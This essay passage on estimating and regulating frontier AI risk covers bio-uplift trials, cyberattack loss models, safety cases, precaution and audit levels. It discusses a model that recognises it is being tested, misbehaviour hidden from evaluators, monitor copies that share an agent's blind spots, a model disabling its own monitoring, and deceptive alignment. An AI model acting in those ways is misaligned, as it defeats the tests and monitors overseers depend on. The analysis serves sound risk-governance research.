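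Forecasts about practical effects have a different record. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. On biology, forecasters expected too much. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half the design was a control group with only the internet, and the other group also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict how many people would finish all three core tasks:

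| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although they knew the laboratory work best.

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise, but they overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help a beginner in a laboratory. A regulator therefore can't correct expert forecasts simply by raising them.

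The trial is good evidence against a large effect from those models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly five people finished in one and four in the other. With numbers that small, AI could have raised the true success rate by as much as 6 percentage points, nearly doubling it. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median forecast of an outbreak rose to 0.7 percent.

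### Modeling cyberattacks step by step

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity has decades of incident data, while the rate of attempted sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used such data to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each, they estimated

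expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into as many as 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They then multiplied the chances of completing each step, given success at the one before. For example, if an attack has five steps and attackers complete each one 60 percent of the time, they succeed overall about 8 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70 percent, they succeed about 17 percent of the time. Errors multiply too, so an analyst who overestimates the chance of each step by a tenth gets a result 61 percent too high.

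The baseline figures, for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, come from police, security companies and press reports, with a good deal of judgment. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of criminal teams in stages:

1. They assumed that ransomware gangs have about 700 affiliates, the partners who carry out attacks. They based this partly on one large gang that had 193.
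2. They assumed that about 200 of these are skilled teams of around ten people.
3. They assumed that 40 percent of the teams attack businesses of the right size, which leaves 80.
4. They took 40 percent as the share that both encrypt and steal data, which leaves 32.
5. About 29 percent of break-ins exploit a software flaw, which leaves about ten teams.

The estimates range from 1 to 40 teams, each making about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The yearly total could therefore be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts, though the extremes are unlikely.

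Published cyberattack statistics don't narrow the estimates much, because companies define an attack differently. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues calculate that if about 3,000 people made them, each would have averaged around 500 a day.

The effect of AI is even harder to estimate, because nobody has data linking a model's score on a hacking test to actual crime. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if AI could solve particular test problems. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them, a procedure called a Delphi study. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every problem, however hard it was.

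Assessing a single kind of attack took 50 estimates from each human expert, so the researchers had a language model play five invented experts to assess the other eight kinds. On the one kind of attack that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the invented experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of losses. AI from October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which covered espionage by governments and ransomware against large companies. The risk fell partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. It also fell because the baseline ranges had long upper tails, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which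 cut off the tail and lowered the average.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models leave out most of what defenders might do in response and assume that attackers get past every safeguard. The models are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter. A security company can see which step of an attack benefits most from AI, and a researcher who thinks there are 100 ransomware teams instead of ten can change that one number.

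### What a capability test can show

The forecasts and the cyber models both depend on tests of what AI can do. Solving a problem in a test shows that an AI system can solve it under those conditions, but a system that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more time. A test score therefore shows the minimum the system can do.

Murray and colleagues base their scores on tasks that AI completes in a single attempt, but a criminal can often try again. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

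The minimum can also rise after the test. A developer may connect the same model to a search engine, laboratory software or other models, or train it further on specialist material. If the weights are public, anyone can do this. Jackson and colleagues therefore focus on whole AI systems, including tools and interfaces. But even a test of the whole system doesn't cover tools that customers add later.

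However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model can help someone cause harm. AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test in April 2025, but the models in the laboratory trial that summer gave novices no measurable help. A score can overstate what a beginner can do with a model even when it understates what the model can do.

Another weakness of behavioral tests is that the model may recognize them. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. The following month, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be under evaluation.

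The low rating could still be right, but clean test results are weaker evidence for it if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model suspects 95 percent of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 50 out of 1,000 clean tests then provide evidence about how it behaves at other times. Its rate of misconduct when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as about 6 percent, whereas 1,000 clean tests that it didn't suspect would have ruled out anything above 0.3 percent. This is a worst case, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic has said that such suspicion makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

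### Attackers who adapt and copies that share faults

Engineers can use past corrosion failures to predict future ones, but past attacks are a less reliable guide because attackers adapt to defenses. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files and now increasingly just steals them. They also cite a security company's finding that ransomware attackers spent an average of 4.5 days inside a victim's network in 2022 and less than a day in 2023, probably because defenders had become better at spotting them. A model based on the 2022 figure would have greatly overestimated how long defenders had to react in 2023.

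Attackers also adapt to AI safeguards. If a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests in a test, people who want to misuse the model will look for the other 1 percent and tell each other what works. The test result may then be a poor guide to the share of dangerous requests the filter stops a month later.

A low rate of past attacks can be a poor guide to future risk. If amateurs have not started pandemics because they lacked the skill, the record doesn't show how many would try once a model supplied that skill.

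Risk is also harder to estimate when many companies use copies of one model, because the copies share its faults. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different system, and each system has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. About ten systems will fail in a typical year, and more than 25 almost never will. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use copies of the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone discovers a trick that makes every copy fail. The expected number of failures is still ten a year, but a regulator would have an 82 percent chance of seeing none in 20 years, and could easily conclude that the model was safe.

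Shared faults also weaken layers of protection. The AI Security Institute notes that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 100 and a monitor with unrelated faults misses one bad action in 100, harm gets through in one task out of 10,000. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and has the same blind spot, it could miss every case, and the rate would be one in 100, which is 100 times the estimate from multiplying the two figures. Developers can test for this by checking whether the monitor misses the cases the agent gets wrong, but only for the kinds of failure they have thought to include.

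### Chance, missing knowledge and disputed models

Some uncertainty about AI risk is due to chance. Even someone who knew how many attackers there were, and how skilled each was, could not say whether one would succeed next year. Other uncertainty is about things research could find out, such as how much an AI model helps a novice in a laboratory. Uncertainty is called deep when experts can't agree on how to model the risk or on the probabilities.

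*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the approach behind the cyber models, explains that the ranges express the experts' lack of knowledge within the model. They don't account for chance variation or the possibility that the model is wrong.

A risk estimate can depend more on assumptions about how an attack unfolds than on the probability assigned to each step. Suppose two analysts agree that a biological attack has five steps and that an attempt at each step has a 20 percent chance of success. The first assumes that any failure ends the attack, which gives an overall chance of 0.03 percent. The second assumes that the attacker can try each step up to ten times, which gives 57 percent. Averaging their answers gives about 28 percent, which neither of them believes. A better estimate of the 20 percent figure would not settle their disagreement, because they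 would need to know how attackers respond to failure, and there are hardly any attacks to study.

Jackson and colleagues observe that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values that go into them. More data therefore helps with some inputs much more than others.

Researchers have improved their knowledge of what models can do the most, because they can test models directly. Evidence on how much models help people has also improved. Parry and colleagues found that the range of respondents' outbreak forecasts narrowed substantially after respondents saw the laboratory results and each other's forecasts. But these results go out of date with each new generation of models. Cyber experts also have a growing record of attacks, though victims often keep quiet and failed attempts rarely become public.

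Other inputs have barely improved. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people would attempt a biological attack, or how many of them would get through the later stages. No study has come close to running the 7,500 trials needed to check a model against HSE's limit in the earlier example. The size of the worst losses is still a guess, and there may be no practical upper limit. It has probably become harder to measure how a model behaves when it detects no sign of a test.

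### The value of rough numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a word such as "moderate" can hide. If two people each estimate the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage, they can see which estimates they disagree on. Numbers can also be checked. Because FRI's experts had given dates for when AI would match virologists, people could see that they were wrong.

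People whose risk estimates differ widely can still agree on cheap safeguards, as they can under the gross disproportion test. Comparisons between safeguards may also be more reliable than estimates of total risk. FRI's median expert thought a package of safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. Someone who thought the total risk was ten times lower could still accept that proportion and use it to choose between safeguards.

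The case against such numbers is that people remember 0.3 percent and forget the 200-fold range around it. A probability in a company's safety report looks like a measurement, although it may come from nine volunteers or a language model simulating five experts. The estimate also omits any route to harm that nobody considered. Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. Those in the later survey may have converged because they learned from the trial, or because they saw one another's answers.

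Rough estimates of AI risk are good enough to rank safeguards, expose assumptions and justify precautions that take little money or effort. But they can't certify that a model's risk is 1 in 6,000 a year, and therefore below a limit of 1 in 5,000, because just choosing different experts can change the estimate by much more than the gap between those two figures.

Risk estimates are also easy to manipulate when developers can choose their own methods. In the ransomware study, simulated experts produced a lower estimate of total risk than human experts did, which gives a developer a reason to prefer simulated ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to name its experts, method and baseline before testing starts, and to publish the full range of answers along with the median.

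## Deciding when the risk cannot be estimated

Regulators often have to make safety decisions without a probability they trust. In 1993 HSE studied crowd safety at Pinner Fair, which brings about 50,000 people a year into the narrow streets of a London suburb. Its staff watched workers set up, run and take down the rides, compared what they saw with codes of practice and similar events, and considered the views of residents and the police. They rated the risks in words instead of calculating the chance of a fatal crush. Simple changes to the fair's layout and organization removed some hazards and reduced others, and HSE found significant improvements the next year.

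HSE could work this way because people knew from experience how to run a safe fair. Nobody has much experience of releasing frontier models.

### Good practice

British regulators look first for relevant good practice, meaning precautions that HSE accepts as the legal minimum for a known hazard. Operators must meet that minimum "irrespective of specific risk estimates," so they can't use a low estimate to justify skipping a standard precaution. HSE discusses each practice with employers, unions and others, but decides for itself whether it satisfies the law.

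HSE acknowledges that a new technology may have no established good practice. The operator should then follow whatever practice applies, look for further measures and weigh each one under the gross disproportion test. An AI developer could borrow established methods for guarding valuable files and controlling who uses a system, but would find much less guidance on stopping a model from helping with a pathogen.

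In Britain, if a prosecutor proves that an employer ignored a relevant part of an Approved Code of Practice, the court can find the employer at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. The Health and Safety Executive considers these codes particularly effective where technology is developing rapidly. An AI code could require outside testers to spend a set time trying to get past a model's filters before release. A developer with a better method could use it, but would have to show that it worked.

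### When a whole industry is careless

Following established good practice protects people only if that practice is adequate. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Several other tows had heard the forecast and taken shelter. The two tugs had only their crews' own radios, which were not working. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs partly responsible because with proper radios they would have received the warning.

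*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to argue that voluntary AI standards may already carry legal weight, because American courts consider what is reasonable as well as what is usual. The paper describes going without a radio as common practice at the time. But the passages reprinted in Whitney's teaching brief, *The T.J. Hooper*, show that Hand found "no custom at all" on radios. One company supplied them and the rest left the matter to their crews. Hand did write that a whole trade can be too slow, but because there was no custom, he only had to decide that the careful company was right and the others "too slack."

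HSE, by contrast, tells its inspectors not to enforce a stricter standard just because a few employers have adopted it, unless HSE has evaluated it and recognized it as good practice. Suppose one of six AI developers pays outsiders to attack its filters before every release. After an accident, an American court could hold the other five negligent if such testing was cheap and would have prevented the harm. In Britain, inspectors would not insist on the testing until HSE had recognized it. The British approach gives companies better notice of what they must do, but a slow regulator delays protection for the public.

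SB 1047 would have let a court compare a developer's safety protocol with its peers' protocols. If every protocol were weak, each developer could truthfully say its own was no worse. But the comparison would not have been conclusive, so a court could still have followed Hand and found a protocol inadequate even if it matched the others.

SB 53 gives a court less guidance. Its main duties, in Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, require a large developer to describe how it approaches "industry-consensus best practices." Because only a few companies train frontier models, a practice that one or two of them resist may never become a consensus.

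In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that federal agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. This would bring American law closer to the British system, in which a public body decides which practices are good enough. The standards could draw on the best practices in companies' own commitments, and an agency could start from what the most careful developer does instead of what most developers do.

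### Requiring more work where failure would be worse

Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours, but nobody can test software to that standard. Testers would have to run a program for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a mechanical system from the known failure rates of its parts. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022) explains that there is no agreed way to do this for design errors in software.

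DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, therefore sets out how carefully engineers must work. They rate the software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A for a catastrophe to level E for no effect on safety, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. Under *AMC 20-115D*, guidance from the European regulator EASA, the applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

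The required testing increases from level C to level A. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if a program opens a valve only when the pressure is high and the aircraft is on the ground, level A tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the valve opens.

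Engineers also have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They have to explain or remove any code that matches no requirement. This helps them catch unintended functions, which aircraft safety analysis has to consider alongside ordinary failures, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*.

None of these methods works on a neural network. Nobody writes a requirement for each thing a language model can do, and its ability to help with a pathogen may come from training that had nothing to do with weapons. Engineers can't find that ability by looking for unexplained code. The coverage tests would also be useless, because a single question runs nearly all of a model's code.

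An AI equivalent would have to control how a developer trains and tests a model. The developer could keep records of the training data, each training run and each later change, and write its test plan before seeing any results. A separate team could attack the model with its safeguards removed. Engineers could plant examples of misbehavior to see whether the monitoring catches them, and confirm that the released model is the one they tested. A model that could contribute to mass deaths would need all of these steps, however unlikely anyone thought the deaths were.

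Aircraft engineers can limit the burden by assigning level A to the flight controls and level E to the cabin entertainment, and keeping the two systems separate. A single AI model both writes poems and answers questions about virology, so the whole model would need the highest level. A developer could separate only the systems around the model, for example by offering a version without internet access.

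Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's documentation and outside validation as a model for AI, and argue that these requirements helped innovation by making liability more certain. But DO-178C contains little explanation of why meeting its objectives makes software safe, and NASA researchers had to reconstruct the implied argument in a report the FAA published. That gap was tolerable in aviation because software developed this way had a long record of safe flights. AI developers have no such record, so a developer could complete every step and still release a dangerous model. Compliance with process rules is therefore better evidence of reasonable care than of low risk.

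### Who has to prove what

Suppose 30 novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help and 30 others plan it without. Four succeed with the model and one without. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large for the group with the model about 18 percent of the time. But the results are also consistent with the model raising the success rate by more than 25 percentage points. The trial doesn't prove that the model is dangerous or that it is safe, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

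| Burden | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Government must prove danger | A suit under SB 1047, or OSHA's limit on benzene | The model stays available |
| Company must prove safety | Certification of a new aircraft, or approval under the MONITOR Act | The company has to wait for better evidence |
| Agency must restrict if it lacks information | EPA's review of new chemicals | Release with restrictions |
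| Company must justify refusing a precaution | The British duty under *Edwards* | Release with every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |

In an ordinary civil case, the government has to prove only that its claim is more likely true than not. The results of this trial might meet that standard for the claim that the model helps novices a little. But to show an unreasonable risk, the government would also need evidence that people would try to use the model this way and could complete the later steps.

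The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they can get better evidence more cheaply than the government can. If the model adds nothing, a study with about 160 people in each group would probably show that it adds less than 5 percentage points. If the government has to prove danger, a developer gains nothing from paying for that study, because the model stays on sale without it. If the developer has to prove safety, it loses revenue every month it goes without the study.

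The burden can also be impossible to meet. Under the earlier assumptions, a developer would need 7,500 trials without a success to show that its model meets HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. Requiring that proof would amount to a ban, so a legislature should instead ask developers to prove something they can test, for example that a skilled team couldn't defeat the safeguards in a month.

HSE does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, but it accepts that a persistent absence may be informative if people have searched thoroughly for the risk. On that view, a developer should get more credit for a month of determined attacks that all failed than for a year in which nobody looked for the risk.

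### Safety cases

A company that has to prove a complex system is safe often writes a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry has formally used safety cases since 1965. The writer divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports those with test results or records. The writer has to explain at each step why the evidence justifies the claim, so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

Feakins and colleagues sketch one for a frontier model. Its main claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. They split this claim into one part about help with weapons and another about deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developer's. For each, they ask what the developer did during development, at deployment and after release. Each branch of the argument ends in evidence, such as an analysis of the training data or the results of monitoring.

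Doubts about the claims in a safety case can add up, even though the case doesn't need to include a single probability of catastrophe. If the main claim depends on ten smaller ones, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent.

Feakins and colleagues, who include specialists in safety engineering and law, argue that safety cases for frontier AI depart too far from established practice. Most of these cases focus on the decision to deploy a finished model and rely on tests that found no dangerous behavior. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. They also criticize a published example that offers evidence for the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two.

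The criticism of late, test-based arguments is convincing, especially for a model that may recognize when it is being tested. But the proposed remedy is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An engineer can explain why a thicker spar makes a wing stronger, while an AI developer can document every training decision without knowing which of them made the model safer.

A company that wants to release a product also has a reason to look for evidence that it is safe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when the resulting document only justifies a decision someone has already made. The best-known case is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that they missed the dangers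 that caused the fire.

One proposed safeguard is a risk case, in which a separate team argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea, and that its inventors meant risk cases to replace safety cases. This objection is a weak reason not to use the two together. A developer's staff know which result their employer wants, so paying someone to argue the other side seems worthwhile, provided that person can see the same evidence.

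### Looking at the consequences

When nobody can say how likely a serious harm is, HSE's rule is to assume that the harmful event will happen and look only at the consequences. If the consequences are unclear as well, its analysts work from credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. If a chemical might cause cancer, for example, they can assume that it does and control it strictly.

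Almost anything would be unacceptable under this rule without some test of which fears to take seriously. HSE therefore requires a good reason to fear serious harm, such as a resemblance to something known to be dangerous or a sound theory of how the harm would occur. A regulator has such a reason if a model matches expert virologists at troubleshooting experiments, but not merely because someone can imagine a disaster involving a model that can't answer basic questions about biology.

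HSE can also reject a design without estimating how often it would fail. It wrote that it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because losing cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction. The same reasoning would apply to the earlier example of a model that disables its own monitoring.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended limited use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks it makes sense when people can't assign probabilities, one option could lead to catastrophe, and avoiding that option doesn't mean giving up too much. The table applies maximin to a hypothetical model, with gains and losses in billions of dollars.

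| Option | If the model is harmless | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | +50 | −1,000 |
| Offer it only to vetted customers | +40 | −5 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |

Applied strictly, maximin favors withholding the model, because losing nothing is better than losing $5 billion. That seems too cautious, since it gives up a possible $40 billion gain to avoid a much smaller loss. Sunstein's conditions avoid this result because a $5 billion loss is not a catastrophe. They still count strongly against publishing the weights, which would gain only $10 billion more than vetted access if the model is harmless. The regulator can then compare withholding the model with vetted access in the ordinary way.

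The main objection to precaution is that forbidding something also carries risks, a point Sunstein himself has made against broader versions of the principle. Suppose the model could also help researchers stop a natural pandemic. Withholding it might then lead to a $1 trillion loss as well, and maximin would no longer favor withholding over publishing. A rule against every action that might cause disaster would forbid both publishing the model and withholding it.

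When regulators cannot estimate a risk, they can partly decide by asking which mistake they could correct. If they withhold a harmless model for six months, they can release it afterward, but they cannot take back a dangerous model's weights once they are published. This test is incomplete because delay also does permanent harm when people die whom the model could have saved. The test favors short delays and limited access over permanent bans.

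The definition of precaution that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference is milder than maximin. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under the same rule for AI, a developer could not use scientific disagreement about the danger as a reason to refuse a cheap filter, but a regulator would need another argument for banning the model.

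### Courts, agencies and independent verifiers

Someone still has to judge whether the practice was good, the process thorough or the safety case convincing. In Britain and the United States, courts have the final say on whether a company complied with the law. Judges can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to answer questions under oath, but they need experts to interpret the tests, and a case can last longer than a model stays on the market. Courts are better at deciding whether a developer broke a written rule than whether its model is safe.

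An agency can act before release if the law allows it. It also needs unredacted reports, staff who can run their own tests, and intelligence about would-be attackers, which private auditors seldom see. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes a law that relies on companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

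Independent verifiers can supply expertise that a government lacks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance and give rough costs for each:

| Level | Access | Time and cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use of the model, with some safeguards turned off, and limited internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out |
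| 2 | Some access to the model's internals, training and test logs, decision records and staff | Months; $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Full access to all models, staff and relevant decisions | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

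Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Even level 4 would cost little compared with SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs.

An auditor at level 1 takes most of the company's statements on trust. That may be enough to detect a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not to learn whether staff follow the safety policy when a release is late. For that, auditors need the internal records and interviews available at level 2. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a developer can change a model within days of an audit.

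Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the audited company pay for level 3 audits, to keep auditors from being lenient with paying clients. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies.

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire their own auditors, but it would have given those auditors a right to unredacted materials and set fines for any who deliberately or recklessly broke its rules. The yearly audit would have covered compliance with all of section 22603, including the ban on unreasonable risk, so auditors would have had to apply the same undefined limit as the courts.
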